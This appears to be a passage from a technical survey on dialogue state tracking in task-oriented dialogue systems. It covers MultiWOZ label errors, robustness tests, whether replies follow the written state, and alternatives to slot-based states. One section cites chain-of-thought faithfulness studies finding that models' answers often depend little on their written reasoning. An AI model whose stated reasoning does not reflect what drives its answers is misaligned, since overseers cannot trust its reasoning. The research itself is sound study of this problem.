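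Later trackers started from models pre-trained on general text. In *Effective Sequence-to-Sequence Dialogue State Tracking*, Zhao, Mahdieh and colleagues (2021) trained T5, a general-purpose text-to-text model, to write the state as a list of slot names and values. The trained model reached 67.1% on MultiWOZ 2.4, against 26.7% for a network of the same design without pre-training. The largest version of D3ST, a 2022 tracker that also reads a description of each slot, has 11 billion parameters and reached 75.9%.

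These are the joint goal accuracies, in percent, on four versions of MultiWOZ:

| Tracker | Year of result | Trained or prompted | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADE | 2019–2021 | trained | 48.6 | 45.6 | 46.6 | 55.1 |
| T5 | 2021 | trained | – | 52.8 | 57.6 | 67.1 |
| D3ST, largest version | 2022 | trained | – | 57.8 | 58.7 | 75.9 |
| TOATOD | 2023 | trained | – | – | 63.8 | – |
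| ChatGPT | 2023 | prompted, no examples | – | 31.5 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2026 | prompted, with examples | – | – | 38.4 | – |
| GEM | 2026 | trained parts plus prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 65.2 | – |
| DKF-DST | 2026 | trained | – | 58.2 | 62.3 | 77.3 |

The two trained systems from 2026 each score highest in their own comparisons. *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026) describes DKF-DST, which first selects the relevant slots and then completes a sentence such as "The user is looking for a taxi from [0] to [1]." The paper gives two sizes for its T5 model, so its lead over D3ST of the same size on version 2.4 is 5.2 points if it used the base size or 1.4 points if it used the largest.

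*GEM* (Zhu, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), built for version 2.2, uses small trained models to decide which slots to fill and a prompted language model to supply the values. It scored 65.19% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model. When Claude did the whole task from a prompt, it scored 32.50% without examples and 38.43% with them. *Hybrid Dialogue State Tracking for Persian Chatbots* (2025) cites a similar score from earlier work for ChatGPT on version 2.1.

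The same language model therefore gains about 27 points when a trained model selects the slots for it to fill. A prompted model probably does badly partly because it lacks information about the annotators' habits, such as whether they count a restaurant the system suggests as part of the state. Today's models are much stronger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, but they wouldn't necessarily have that information either.

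In the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD), about 77% of the test conversations involve a service absent from the training data. *PyTOD* (Coca, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports the best state tracking on this dataset with a trained model that writes the state as Python code. A line such as `x1.destination_city = "San Diego"` updates only one slot, so the model doesn't have to rewrite the whole state at every turn.

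### Errors in the labels

The MultiWOZ labels come from the paid workers who played the clerk. They had to record the state while also searching the database and writing replies, and they made many mistakes. Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021), in *MultiWOZ 2.4*, compare the scores of two trackers on the original dataset and its corrected versions. One is TRADE and the other is SUMBT, which picks values from a list:

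| Version | Main changes to the labels | Share affected | TRADE | SUMBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (2018) | original labels | – | 48.6% | 48.8% |
| 2.1 (2019) | new workers relabelled the states | 40% of turns | 45.6% | 49.0% |
| 2.2 (2020) | invented values removed, alternative wordings accepted | 17.3% of utterances | 46.6% | 49.7% |
| 2.3 (2020) | mainly labels for what each speaker is doing, some states | not comparable | 49.2% | 52.9% |
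| 2.4 (2021) | validation and test states corrected | 41% of turns in those sets | 55.1% | 61.9% |

*MultiWOZ 2.1* (Eric, Goel and colleagues, 2019) tested five trackers, and the corrections in version 2.1 of the dataset lowered the scores of all five. The most frequent correction, made 6,279 times, changed an empty slot to "dontcare". This value is hard for trackers to recognise because users express indifference in so many ways. One tracker left "dontcare" slots empty 331 times on version 2.0 and 748 times on version 2.1.

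In *MultiWOZ 2.2*, Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) report that the labels of 3,128 turns in version 2.1 still contained invented values, which the user could not have asked for. In one conversation, the user asks for moderately priced British food and the label already names the restaurant One Seven, which the clerk only suggests in the next message. In another, the user wants a taxi that arrives by the time of an 11:00 booking, but the labelled arrival time is 10:45. The 15-minute margin is sensible, but a tracker can't infer that this worker chose to add it.

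Workers also followed different rules. *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (Qian, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) compares two conversations in which the clerk suggests All Saints Church and the user asks for more information about it. Only the first conversation's label includes the church's name, so when the tracker SimpleTOD wrote the name in the second, the scoring counted it as a mistake. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (2020) also traces inconsistent labels to differences in how workers interpreted the task, and notes that such inconsistencies can arise even when everyone tries to follow the same rules.

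Qian and colleagues made the labels more consistent in over 70% of conversations, including those used for training. With the new labels, joint goal accuracy rose from 45.6% on version 2.2 to 55.2% for TRADE, from 53.6% to 62.1% for SimpleTOD, and from 56.0% to 67.4% for DST-BART, a tracker built on another pre-trained model.

Ye and colleagues corrected only the validation and test sets, going through them twice in a month. All eight trackers they tested scored higher, by between 5.4 and 17.3 points. STAR gained the most, going from 56.4% to 73.6%. Since STAR had the same training labels in both cases, most of this gain must come from states that were already right but were marked wrong under the old labels.

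These errors limit how well an accurate tracker can score on version 2.1. The corrections changed the label at 39.7% of test turns, so a tracker that agreed with every label in version 2.4 would score only about 60% on version 2.1, or a little more if the scoring script ignored differences in spelling. According to Ye and colleagues, the best score on version 2.1 at the time was also around 60%. To score much higher, a tracker would have had to reproduce the workers' mistakes, which it could partly learn to do from the training data.

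Noise in the labels also hid differences between designs. Zhao and colleagues compared T5 pre-trained to fill in missing stretches of text with T5 pre-trained to continue a text. The two scored 52.8% and 52.5% on version 2.1, but 67.1% and 63.0% on version 2.4. Rankings can also reverse. In Ye and colleagues' tests, TripPy, a tracker that relies heavily on copying, beat another tracker, SOM-DST, by 55.2% to 51.2% on version 2.1. On version 2.4, SOM-DST led by 66.8% to 64.8%.

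Different scoring scripts also make results harder to compare. Li, Yavuz and colleagues (*CoCo*, 2020) scored TripPy on version 2.1 with the script written for SimpleTOD and got 61.3%, about six points more than Ye and colleagues got.

A score against labels therefore measures agreement with a particular group of annotators, and a tracker with a low score may still have recorded correctly what the user wanted. But because both the state and the label consist of words, a person can read them next to the conversation and decide which is right. Ye and colleagues asked five students to compare old and new labels in this way for 50 conversations. The students preferred the new label at around 20% of turns and the old one at about 1%.

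Some disagreements over labels have no right answer. If a user says "the hotel does not need to have internet though", the internet slot could reasonably be "no" or "dontcare". Ye and colleagues also found it hard to decide whether "hotel" means a hotel or any place to stay. Further corrections can make such labels consistent, but they can't show what the user meant.

### Unfamiliar values and combinations

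Even with clean labels, test results don't show how well a tracker would work with new users, because the test conversations closely resemble the training data. Li and colleagues found that 96.8% of the restaurant names in the MultiWOZ test set and 99.4% of the train destinations also occur in the training set. The same slots also tend to appear together. Users often give the size of their party with a day or time but rarely with a type of food, although "I want to book a Chinese restaurant for 8 people" is an ordinary request.

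Li and colleagues' method, CoCo, creates test messages that break these patterns. It takes the slots the user filled in one message, drops some, adds others and changes the values. A language model then writes a message that expresses the altered request and fits the system's previous question. Two filters discard messages that leave out a requested value or mention a slot that isn't in the request. Since CoCo writes each message to match a known state, the correct answer is known in advance.

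The researchers tested TRADE, SimpleTOD and TripPy, all trained on version 2.1. Paraphrasing the original messages by translating them into German and back lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Replacing the values with unseen ones from the test set's vocabulary lowered it by up to 11.8 points, and using values from outside the dataset lowered it by about 10 more. When the messages also contained unusual combinations of slots, TRADE's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 18.6%. Of those 18.6 points, 13.8 come from turns in which the user gave no new information and CoCo changed nothing, so TRADE got almost none of the altered turns right.

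The drop seems to come mainly from the training data. After Li and colleagues added messages similar to the altered ones to that data, TripPy's score on the hardest test rose from 35.5% to 56.2%, close to its 61.3% on the original test. Badly written messages don't explain the drop. When people checked samples of 100 turns, they judged that 96% to 99% of the altered messages expressed the intended request exactly, compared with 85% of the original ones.

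Qian and colleagues replaced names in the test conversations with names from SGD, and DST-BART's score fell from 56.0% to 27.0%. In one conversation, the clerk offers the Hotel Kings Cross and the user accepts, but the tracker records "a and b guest house", which nobody has mentioned. Sequicity had handled altered values well by copying them. But TRADE and TripPy can copy too, so being able to copy isn't enough if a tracker has learned that familiar names are usually right. These trackers date from 2019 to 2021, and the score of a recent language model, trained on far more names, may fall less.

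In a voice assistant, speech recognition may get the user's words wrong before they reach the tracker. *Speak & Spell* (2024) uses a language model to add plausible speech-recognition errors to training conversations. In one example, a request for a vegetarian restaurant becomes "I'd hike to find a veggie tarian restroom, if possible." A tracker that copied "veggie tarian" would produce a state that matches its input but not what the user wanted.

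### Missed, outdated and invented values

A tracker can miss a value, keep one the user has replaced, or write one the user never gave. A program can catch some of these mistakes more easily than others.

PyTOD catches some missed values by comparing the state with what the system has just asked. In Coca and colleagues' example, the system asks for a departure date and a destination, and the user gives both. The model writes only the destination, under the name `to_city`, which doesn't exist in this service. The program gives the model a list of valid names, and the model picks `destination_city`. The program then detects that the date is still missing and prompts the model to find it in the conversation. This check only covers slots that the system asked about. If the user had volunteered a preference for a window seat and the model had missed it, the check wouldn't have caught the omission.

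Outdated values are a particular risk for trackers that read their own previous state, as Sequicity does. Zhao and colleagues compared a tracker that reads the whole conversation with one that reads its previous state and only the latest exchange. On version 2.4, the whole-conversation tracker scored 66.6% and the other 57.0%. They examined the failures and found that the lower-scoring tracker did worse mainly because it had trouble recovering from earlier mistakes. The gap was only 2 points on version 2.1, so noisy labels had hidden most of this weakness too.

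Rereading the whole conversation doesn't remove the risk of using an outdated value, because the old value is still there. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) finds that a value the user has replaced still influences what a language model does next. A simple search of the conversation can't detect that a value is outdated, because the user did say it.

Invented values often reflect the training data. In a conversation from Qian and colleagues, the user asks to travel on Wednesday, and SimpleTOD records the day correctly but adds Cambridge as the destination, although nobody has mentioned it. Cambridge is the destination in about half of the dataset's conversations about trains, so it is a reasonable guess.

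Treating every value that doesn't occur in the conversation as invented would raise many false alarms. Wang and colleagues collected 936 pairs in which the labelled value differed from the words that supported it. In 68% of them, the user had expressed the value differently, for example by saying "movie theaters" for "cinema". Another 13% were spelling mistakes, and only 19% were errors in the label.

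Reducing one type of error can also increase another. DKF-DST gives each slot a relevance score and ignores those below a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raised the share of relevant slots it found from 98.1% to 99.8%, but reduced the share of selected slots that were relevant from 96.8% to 52.3%. DKF-DST uses 0.8, even though the tracker can't fill a slot it has discarded.

### Confidence scores and confirmation by the user

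A system that could reliably estimate which values are doubtful could ask the user about only those. Trackers that choose from a list already produce a probability for each value. The 2014 contest run by Henderson and colleagues scored trackers on their top choices and on the squared distance between these probabilities and the right answer. If a tracker gives French 0.7 and Italian 0.3 and the user wants French, its penalty is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$. If it is certain of Italian, the penalty is 2.

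The probability of a generated state is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the model writes "French" with probability 0.9 and then "cheap" with probability 0.8, the state has probability 0.72. This can understate the model's confidence in a value that has several spellings, because "centre" and "center" share the probability. The probability can also be high for a wrong value. A model trained on labels learns to predict what the annotators would write, so it might well give Cambridge a high probability before the user has named a destination.

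Even a rough confidence score can stop a tracker from replacing the user's words with a wrong value. The tracker of Wang and colleagues finds the user's words, such as "high end", and then looks for the closest value on its list. If the similarity is too low, it keeps the user's words. When the researchers removed 70% of the list, joint goal accuracy on MultiWOZ 2.1 was 13.2% if the tracker always converted to a listed value, and 46.0% if it converted only when the similarity exceeded 0.7. With the complete list, both rules gave 54.9%.

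Only the user knows what the state should be, and an explicit state can be read back to them. PyTOD does this before it makes a booking. In Coca and colleagues' sample conversation, the user wants a table at Nando's Oval and gives only the time. The system asks, "For two, 7pm at Nando's Oval, tomorrow?" The user hasn't said how many people are coming, so the system suggests two, which enters the state only once the user agrees. If the user gives a different number, the model writes a new line of code that replaces the old value.

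Coca and colleagues evaluate PyTOD on recorded conversations, in which the user's next message is fixed in advance and can't react to PyTOD's mistakes. Their accuracy scores therefore don't measure how often a real person would notice a wrong value in such a question. Missed values are probably harder to notice than wrong ones. If the user had asked for a table outside and the tracker had missed it, the question would be the same, and the user would have to notice that it doesn't mention sitting outside.

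## Does the reply follow the state that the system wrote?

When a user confirms a state that the system has read back, we know that the state is correct, but not that the system will act on it. In most of the designs described so far, information about what the user wants can also reach the reply without passing through the written state.

### Routes around the state

Sequicity leaves the least room for the reply to depart from the written state, because its reply decoder has no direct access to the conversation. But the reply decoder starts from the state decoder's last hidden vector and attends to all the vectors that the state decoder computed while writing the span. In Lei and colleagues' equations, the state decoder computes the vector for each position from the previous word, before it chooses the word for that position. So if someone changed "French" to "Chinese" afterwards, the vector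 from which the network predicted "French" would stay the same.

In SEDST, the tracker of Jin and colleagues, the reply decoder attends to the previous reply and the user's latest message as well as the state. After turn 4 of the restaurant example, the decoder can find "French" in the user's message. It also copies words from the state using the probabilities behind them, which a reader doesn't see. Suppose the first position holds "French" with probability 0.55 and "Italian" with probability 0.45, and the decoder copies from that position with a total probability of 0.8. The next word of the reply is then "French" with probability 0.44 and "Italian" with probability 0.36. If the 0.45 had gone to "Chinese" instead, the printed state would look the same, but the decoder could not have copied "Italian" from that position.

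SimpleTOD's reply can draw on the entire conversation. Two later systems, UBAR and MTTOD, also condition each turn on every earlier state, database result and action, according to *Building Markovian Generative Architectures over Pretrained LM Backbones* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2022). After turn 4, their input would contain the outdated "Italian" at least four times, once in the user's first request and once in each of the three earlier states.

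### What the database search depends on

The database search is different, because ordinary code usually computes the query from the state alone. Kulhánek, Hudeček and colleagues (2021), in *AuGPT*, write this out for a system built on GPT-2 much like SimpleTOD. If $c$ is the conversation, $b$ the state and $r$ the reply, then

$$p(r \mid c) = \sum_b p(r \mid \text{Query}(b), b, c)\; p(b \mid c)$$

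The conversation appears next to the state among the inputs to the reply, but the query takes only $b$.

A reply's template and the details that fill its placeholders can therefore come from different sources. If the state wrongly held Italian after turn 4, SimpleTOD could produce "Prezzo is a cheap French restaurant", taking the name from the state and "French" from the user's message.

If a system uses placeholders for cuisines as well, the network hardly needs the specific cuisine. *Conditional Generation and Snapshot Learning in Neural Dialogue Systems* (2016), by the team behind the Cambridge restaurant system, reports better replies when the network received a succinct version of the state instead of the full one. Its explanation is that which value the state holds doesn't help when the network only writes a template. So the template may rightly stay the same when the cuisine in the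 state changes.

### Edit tests and bottleneck tests on the restaurant example

An edit test on the restaurant example could use any of these three changes to the written state:

| Edit | If the system uses its state | If it bypasses its state |
|---|---|---|
| After turn 3, change the requested slot from phone number to address | the reply gives the address | the reply gives the phone number, as the user asked |
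| After turn 4, change French to Chinese | the reply offers a Chinese restaurant | the reply describes the restaurant as French |
| After turn 4, delete cheap | the system considers restaurants at any price, or asks about the price | the reply still promises somewhere cheap |

Changing the food or price range will change the search, because code runs the search. To test whether the network also responds, researchers can change only the state and keep the old database result. The edit from phone number to address is a particularly direct test, since the network generates the placeholder that goes into the template.

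The results need careful interpretation because an edited state contradicts the conversation. A system that ignores "Chinese" in the edited state because the user asked for French is serving the user well. But a system that passes every edit test will also act on every tracking error, so the user depends on the state being correct. In one of Kulhánek and colleagues' examples, the user has booked a train for one person and then wants a restaurant table. AuGPT's state copies the number of people from the train booking, and the system books the table without asking.

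A bottleneck test hides the conversation from the later stages. After turn 4, "French" and "cheap" are enough for those stages to run the search and offer a restaurant. After turn 3, the state holds "Italian", "cheap" and a request for the phone number, but not the name of the restaurant the system proposed. If several restaurants match, the system could give the number of the wrong one. This failure would show that the state is incomplete, not that the system ignores it.

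A bottleneck test can also fail because the input is unfamiliar. A network that always had the conversation history during training may write poor replies without it, even if the state contains everything it needs. Training a new system without the history avoids this problem, but the results then apply to that system and not the original. If the new system does well, its replies must depend on the state, provided that it doesn't also pass hidden vectors to the reply generator, as Sequicity does.

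### Measuring dependence with probabilities

An edit can make a reply less likely without changing the reply that the system actually produces. A measure from research on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can detect such smaller effects. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace one step with an irrelevant fact and calculate

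$$\text{score}_i = \log p(a \mid q, s) - \log p(a \mid q, s^{(i)})$$

where $q$ is the question, $s$ the original steps, $s^{(i)}$ the steps after the replacement of step $i$, and $a$ the original answer. To apply this to a dialogue system, we can put the conversation in place of the question, the state in place of the steps and the reply in place of the answer. If the original reply has probability 0.6 when the state holds French and 0.15 when it holds Chinese, the score is $\ln(0.6/0.15) \approx 1.39$. A score of 0 means that the edit made no difference.

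In their main version, Swaroop and colleagues let the model write new steps after the altered one, while in a "static" version they keep the later steps as they were. For a dialogue system, the main version would mean rerunning the search and choosing the action again after the edit. The static version would keep the old search result and action, so it would measure only the direct effect of the state on the reply.

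Tests of this kind often find that answers depend only weakly on the written reasoning. The three models that Swaroop and colleagues examined initially scored between 0.03 and 0.09 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about facts, so replacing a step typically made the original answer only 3% to 9% less likely. On school mathematics problems, they scored between 0.58 and 1.16. Further training on examples in which the replacement had an effect raised the scores to between 0.45 and 0.72 on StrategyQA and between 1.12 and 1.71 on the mathematics problems, without significantly changing accuracy. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into the output of 12 open models and judged 49.7% of outputs unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer conflicted without explanation. A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its faithfulness. In *Project Ariadne*,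 Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o. The answer stayed essentially the same for 96% of science questions but only 20% of mathematics questions. The audit was small, and the paper gives its size as both 500 queries and 30 reasoning traces.

A likely reason for the difference is that a model can recall a fact without the written steps but needs them for a calculation. If so, a dialogue state may matter little in a short conversation, where the model can easily work out again what the user wants, but more in a long one. This is an analogy, not a result about dialogue systems.

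### Evidence from dialogue systems

The research on Sequicity, SEDST, SimpleTOD and AuGPT seems to provide only indirect evidence, with no test in which someone changes a trained system's written state and records how the reply changes.

Lei and colleagues removed the search result from the input to Sequicity's reply decoder. On KVRET, success F1 fell from 0.811 to 0.759 and the replies became less similar to human ones. Since the search result depends only on the span, the span must normally affect the reply, at least through the search result. The experiment doesn't measure how much the decoder uses the values in the span directly.

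Hosseini-Asl and colleagues report what happens when a system receives the true state instead of its own prediction. They compare SimpleTOD with DAMD, the system whose span gives the domain before each slot. On MultiWOZ 2.0, when both systems also received the true database results, the scores were as follows:

| System | State | Offered a suitable item | Supplied all requested details |
|---|---|---|---|
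| SimpleTOD | predicted | 78.1% | 63.4% |
| SimpleTOD | true | 84.0% | 72.8% |
| DAMD | predicted | 76.3% | 60.4% |
| DAMD | true | 89.2% | 77.9% |

Both systems do better with true states, so the states probably affect the replies. DAMD gains about twice as much as SimpleTOD. According to Liu and colleagues, DAMD reads only the previous state, the previous reply and the new utterance, so it is less able to make up for a wrong state by rereading the conversation. But DAMD may also have made more mistakes in predicting states, in which case true states would help it more.

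The effect on SimpleTOD is less clear when it receives no database results. Giving it the true state raises the share of dialogues with a suitable item from 84.4% to 88.9%, but lowers the share in which it supplied all requested details from 70.1% to 67.1%. Also giving it the true action raises the second share to 85.8%. Many of the failures therefore seem to arise after the system has written the state, in the step that determines what it says.

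This is weaker evidence than an edit test would give. A true state agrees with the conversation, so a better reply could draw on either the state or the conversation. Many of the predicted states were also already right, so replacing them changed nothing.

Liu and colleagues come closest to a bottleneck test. They trained GPT-2 and T5 to write the new state $b_t$, action $a_t$ and reply $r_t$ from a shortened history:

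$$p(b_t, a_t, r_t \mid b_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the user's new utterance. They call such a model Markovian, which means that the previous state is supposed to contain everything that still matters from earlier turns. With all the labels in MultiWOZ 2.1, the shortened history made little difference:

| System | Language model | What it reads | Offered a suitable item | Supplied all requested details |
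|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleTOD | GPT-2 | whole conversation | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| UBAR | GPT-2 | whole conversation and earlier states | 84.6% | 73.1% |
| Markovian | GPT-2 | previous state and latest exchange | 84.5% | 72.8% |
| MTTOD | T5 | whole conversation and earlier states | 85.7% | 76.0% |
| Markovian | T5 | previous state and latest exchange | 84.6% | 75.2% |

The differences between the Markovian models and UBAR or MTTOD are not statistically significant, but the shortened history was a clear advantage with fewer labels. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 10% of the labelled dialogues, the Markovian version supplied all the requested details in 49.6% of test dialogues, compared with 35.7% for a version with the full history. With 20%, the figures were 59.9% and 50.7%. The researchers suggest that a model with a longer input overfits more easily when it has little data.

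These results show that written states can carry most of what the replies need from earlier turns. But on turn 4 of the restaurant example, a Markovian model can compose its reply by taking "French" from the latest message and "cheap" from the previous state, without using the new state. Deleting "cheap" from the new state might therefore not change the reply. A full bottleneck would hide the latest exchange and the previous state from the part that composes the reply. More recent work on language-model assistants, including OODA-Tool and ABBEL, also tests systems with the history removed.

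Kulhánek and colleagues alter written states as a training method. In half of the examples in each batch, they replace the state with one from another conversation, replace the reply, or give every slot a different valid value, sometimes combining these changes. A classifier at the end of the sequence learns to detect the altered examples. Earlier work had swapped whole states and replies. Changing the slot values makes the task harder because the state still concerns the right domain.

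In conversations with a simulated user, AuGPT succeeded 60.1% of the time with this training, 57.8% with the earlier version and 57.1% without the classifier. This suggests that learning to detect mismatches helps a little, but not that AuGPT's replies depend more on its states. The classifier also receives the conversation, so it can learn to detect when a state contradicts the user without using the reply.

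Having the right information in the input doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *BEDA* (2025) describes agents in a game in which a keeper tries to mislead a burglar. The agents received written beliefs about the other player, and the paper attributes some failures to their not using those beliefs effectively. In one example, the keeper's last message left out what the belief said, so the burglar was not misled. (Another belief in that example was simply wrong.)

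### Finding contradictions

Checking whether a reply contradicts the state is easier than measuring how much the reply depends on it. If the state records French as the cuisine and the reply offers an Italian restaurant, the reply has not followed the state, however the system works inside. Agreement is weaker evidence that the reply followed the state, since the state and the reply could each come directly from the conversation.

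Users often can't tell when a reply contradicts the database. In a shared task, crowd workers talked to competing systems and judged 82.6% of their conversations with AuGPT successful, a higher share than for the winning system. When the organisers also checked the information against the database, AuGPT's success rate was 62.0% and the winner's was 70.2%. Kulhánek and colleagues had experts test a later version in 130 conversations, and invented details were by far the most common error, with 21 cases.

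Qin, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD*, built a dataset for training automatic detectors of contradictions. They took 3,190 dialogue excerpts from KVRET and altered many of the final replies. A program swapped in different values to contradict the database, and people rewrote replies to contradict the user's latest question or the earlier conversation. In one example, the driver asks for directions to a petrol station called Valero, and the altered reply gives a route to Willows Market with heavy traffic. This contradicts the question, the earlier conversation, and the database, which lists no traffic there.

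A detector has to identify which of the three kinds of contradiction are present. The best model got all three answers right for 51.3% of replies, while human experts did so for 93.2%. The model did worst on contradictions with the earlier conversation, partly because it had trouble identifying what a question like "can I have the address" referred to. A written state that named the place might help. The detector's scores still correlated strongly with human judgments (0.9) when Qin and colleagues applied it to the output of four dialogue systems, but four systems are too few for this to be very reassuring.

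*Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) uses explicit rules instead of a trained detector. It treats every value in a dialogue, and every stated number of matches, as a variable. Six types of constraint limit which combinations of values are allowed. For example, if the user asks for Spanish food and the system later refers to the same choice, both variables must have the same value. If the system says there are three Spanish restaurants, the database must contain exactly three. A program called a constraint solver finds all the valid combinations, and the dialogue is consistent if it matches one of them. If it doesn't, the closest valid combination shows which values to correct.

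Labruna and colleagues tested this on 108 dialogue-database pairs, half of which they had made inconsistent by changing values at random. With MultiWOZ's human annotations, the method classified 91.6% of the pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when it considered each turn separately, since many contradictions only show up across turns. It was 75.9% when GPT-4o, rather than human annotators, extracted the values. The rules therefore work fairly well, and most of the additional errors come from misreading the dialogue.

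They also removed the values from 950 MultiWOZ dialogues and asked language models to fill the gaps from a database. GPT-4o and o1 each satisfied every constraint in only 14% of the dialogues. This score makes the models look worse than they are, because a dialogue has about ten gaps on average and a single wrong value makes the whole dialogue count as inconsistent. The gaps are also all marked the same way, so in "a [MASK] restaurant" the model can't always tell whether the original word was a cuisine or a price range, but the constraints require a value of the original type. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

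The models in this experiment had to fill in the user's wishes as well as the system's answers, so the 14% doesn't measure how often a reply follows a given state. Neither this method nor CI-ToD compares a reply with the state that the system wrote. The constraint solver should need only a small extension to do this, because a state already consists of slots and values. If the food slot in the state is French, an added constraint could require any restaurant that the reply offers to have French in its food column.

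## What does an explicit state leave out, and what does it cost?

Comparing a reply with the written state catches only mistakes about things the state records. If a user asks for somewhere quiet and the state has no slot for noise, a reply that offers a karaoke bar will still pass the check. Critics also object that an explicit state hides uncertainty, requires a lot of labelling, and adds errors and delay.

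### A request that fits no slot

Suppose a user wants "somewhere quiet, but not Italian unless it's cheap", and the state has one slot each for food, price range and area. No slot can record "quiet". The rest of the request concerns only food and price, but it doesn't fit either. The user will accept any restaurant that is cheap or isn't Italian. If the state holds "cheap", the search misses expensive French restaurants. If it holds "French", the search misses cheap Italian ones. If it holds neither, the results include expensive Italian restaurants. No choice of one value per slot works, because the search joins the slots with "and", while this request needs "or" and "not".

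Designers could add a slot for noise, but they can't foresee everything. In *SUQL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) collected questions that crowd workers put to a restaurant chatbot. More than 49% of the questions needed both database fields and free text such as customer reviews. According to *HyKnow* (2021), the usual slot-based state doesn't change on turns that the system answers from documents.

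*Q-TOD* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2022) replaces the slots with a query in ordinary language. An off-the-shelf search tool finds the three database entries that best match the query, and the model writes its reply from these entries and the conversation. The query could be "quiet restaurant, not Italian unless cheap", which keeps the user's whole request. But the search tool ranks entries by their similarity to the query, and this method handles "not" badly. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants easy parking. If only one review mentions parking, it may be the closest match even if it says "the parking is hard".

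On CamRest676, Q-TOD had an entity F1 of 76.8, while a system of the same size that reads the whole database as text scored 72.8. The latent-state system of Wen, Liu and colleagues scored 53.6, but its network was much smaller and had no pre-training, so this gap is weak evidence about latent states. Tian and colleagues also tried searching with the whole conversation instead of a written query. On KVRET, this lowered entity F1 only from 71.1 to 69.6. When they joined conversations from three datasets into longer ones, the difference grew to more than 20 points. A short query seems to help most when much of the conversation is no longer relevant.

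Other designs use a program as the state. *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (Andreas, Bufe and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which the model translates each message into a short program, and running the program extends a graph of everything computed so far. The operator `refer` finds something that came up earlier, and `revise` copies an earlier computation and replaces one part. If a user asks what day of the week the next retreat starts and then says "What about in 2021?", the new program only has to specify the year and the kind of thing it replaces. Likewise, if a user looking for cheap Italian food switched to French, "cheap" would stay in place.

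Programs can express the condition on food and price as "price is cheap, or food is not Italian". In *ThingTalk*, Lam, Campagna and colleagues (2022) present a language with such filters and report that it can precisely represent 98% of the MultiWOZ test set. They write that the dataflow system's constraints don't support "and", "or" and "not", but Andreas and colleagues describe those constraints as built from such connectives. A program in either language can search for a quiet restaurant only if the database has a field for noise.

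SUQL fills this gap by adding a function to the database language SQL that puts a question to free text. A query for the whole request might look like this:

```
SELECT name FROM restaurants
WHERE answer(reviews, 'is this restaurant quiet?') = 'Yes'
  AND (price = 'cheap' OR NOT 'italian' = ANY(cuisines))
LIMIT 3;
```

Ordinary code checks the price and cuisine first. A language model then judges the reviews of the remaining restaurants until it finds three quiet ones. On data from the review site Yelp, Liu and colleagues' agent found a restaurant that met all the user's requirements 90.3% of the time. A system that turned the database into text and searched it by similarity did so 63.4% of the time.

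| Form of state | "quiet" | "not Italian unless it's cheap" | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots | no place for it | no combination of values fits | the search ignores part of the request |
| Query in words | recorded | recorded | the search tool may overlook "not" |
| Dataflow or ThingTalk program | needs a field for noise | recorded | the model may write the wrong program |
| SUQL query | recorded as a question | recorded | the model may also misjudge the reviews |

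All four are explicit, so the narrowness of slots is not in itself a reason to use latent states. Searching a database with slots involves no guesswork, but a more flexible state can introduce some. With SUQL, for example, a person can read the query and notice a misplaced "not", but a language model decides which restaurants count as quiet.

### The hotel that the state doesn't name

Wu, Alnuhait and colleagues (2023), in *Using Textual Interface to Align External Knowledge...*, criticize the slot-based state for a different omission. The network that writes the reply template is often given only the number of matching hotels, not the one that will fill the placeholder. It may therefore write that the hotel has free parking before ordinary code inserts the name of a hotel that has none. In one of their examples, MTTOD makes this mistake with a hotel called Cityroomz.

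Wu and colleagues' own system reads a page of text that shows the current constraints, the number of matches, the first few matches and the status of any booking. It then chooses whether to search, book or reply. To create training data, they replayed the MultiWOZ conversations on this interface. They found potential inconsistencies in 2,373 of the 10,438 dialogues (23%), where a reply mentioned something the system couldn't have inferred from the earlier conversation. This figure includes more than failures of slots, since Wu and colleagues attribute the inconsistencies to labelling errors and the complexity of conversations that cover several domains.

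One person then held 21 conversations with each system. The new system met the user's goal in 19 (90.5%) and MTTOD in 10 (47.6%). This large gap rests on one person's judgment. The page of text is also an explicit state that anyone can read, so the result supports a fuller written state over a hidden one.

The paper also shows a problem with two popular scores. Wu and colleagues scored a system that answers every message with the same six placeholders, for the name, phone number, address, postcode, booking reference and ID. By the standard script, it supplied all the requested details in 88.9% of dialogues, compared with 80.3% for the best real system in the comparison. SimpleTOD and the Markovian models were compared on scores of this kind, so small differences between them may partly reflect how many placeholders each system writes.

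### Keeping more than one possibility

A written state usually holds one value per slot, however doubtful that value is. Suppose a voice assistant hears a word that could be "Italian" or "Indian" and writes "Italian". If the user then rejects Italian, a system that reads only its previous state has no record that Indian was the other candidate.

An older approach keeps a probability for every possible state. It treats the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the system must act without seeing the true state. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, give the standard update, which has two steps:

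$$\bar b(s') = \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s), \qquad b_{\text{new}}(s') = \frac{1}{N}\, Z(o \mid s', a)\, \bar b(s')$$

In a dialogue, $b(s)$ is the probability that the user wants $s$, $a$ is what the system says, and $o$ is the input it receives next. $T$ gives the probability that the user's wishes change between turns, and $Z$ gives the probability of receiving $o$ from a user who wants $s'$. Dividing by $N$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
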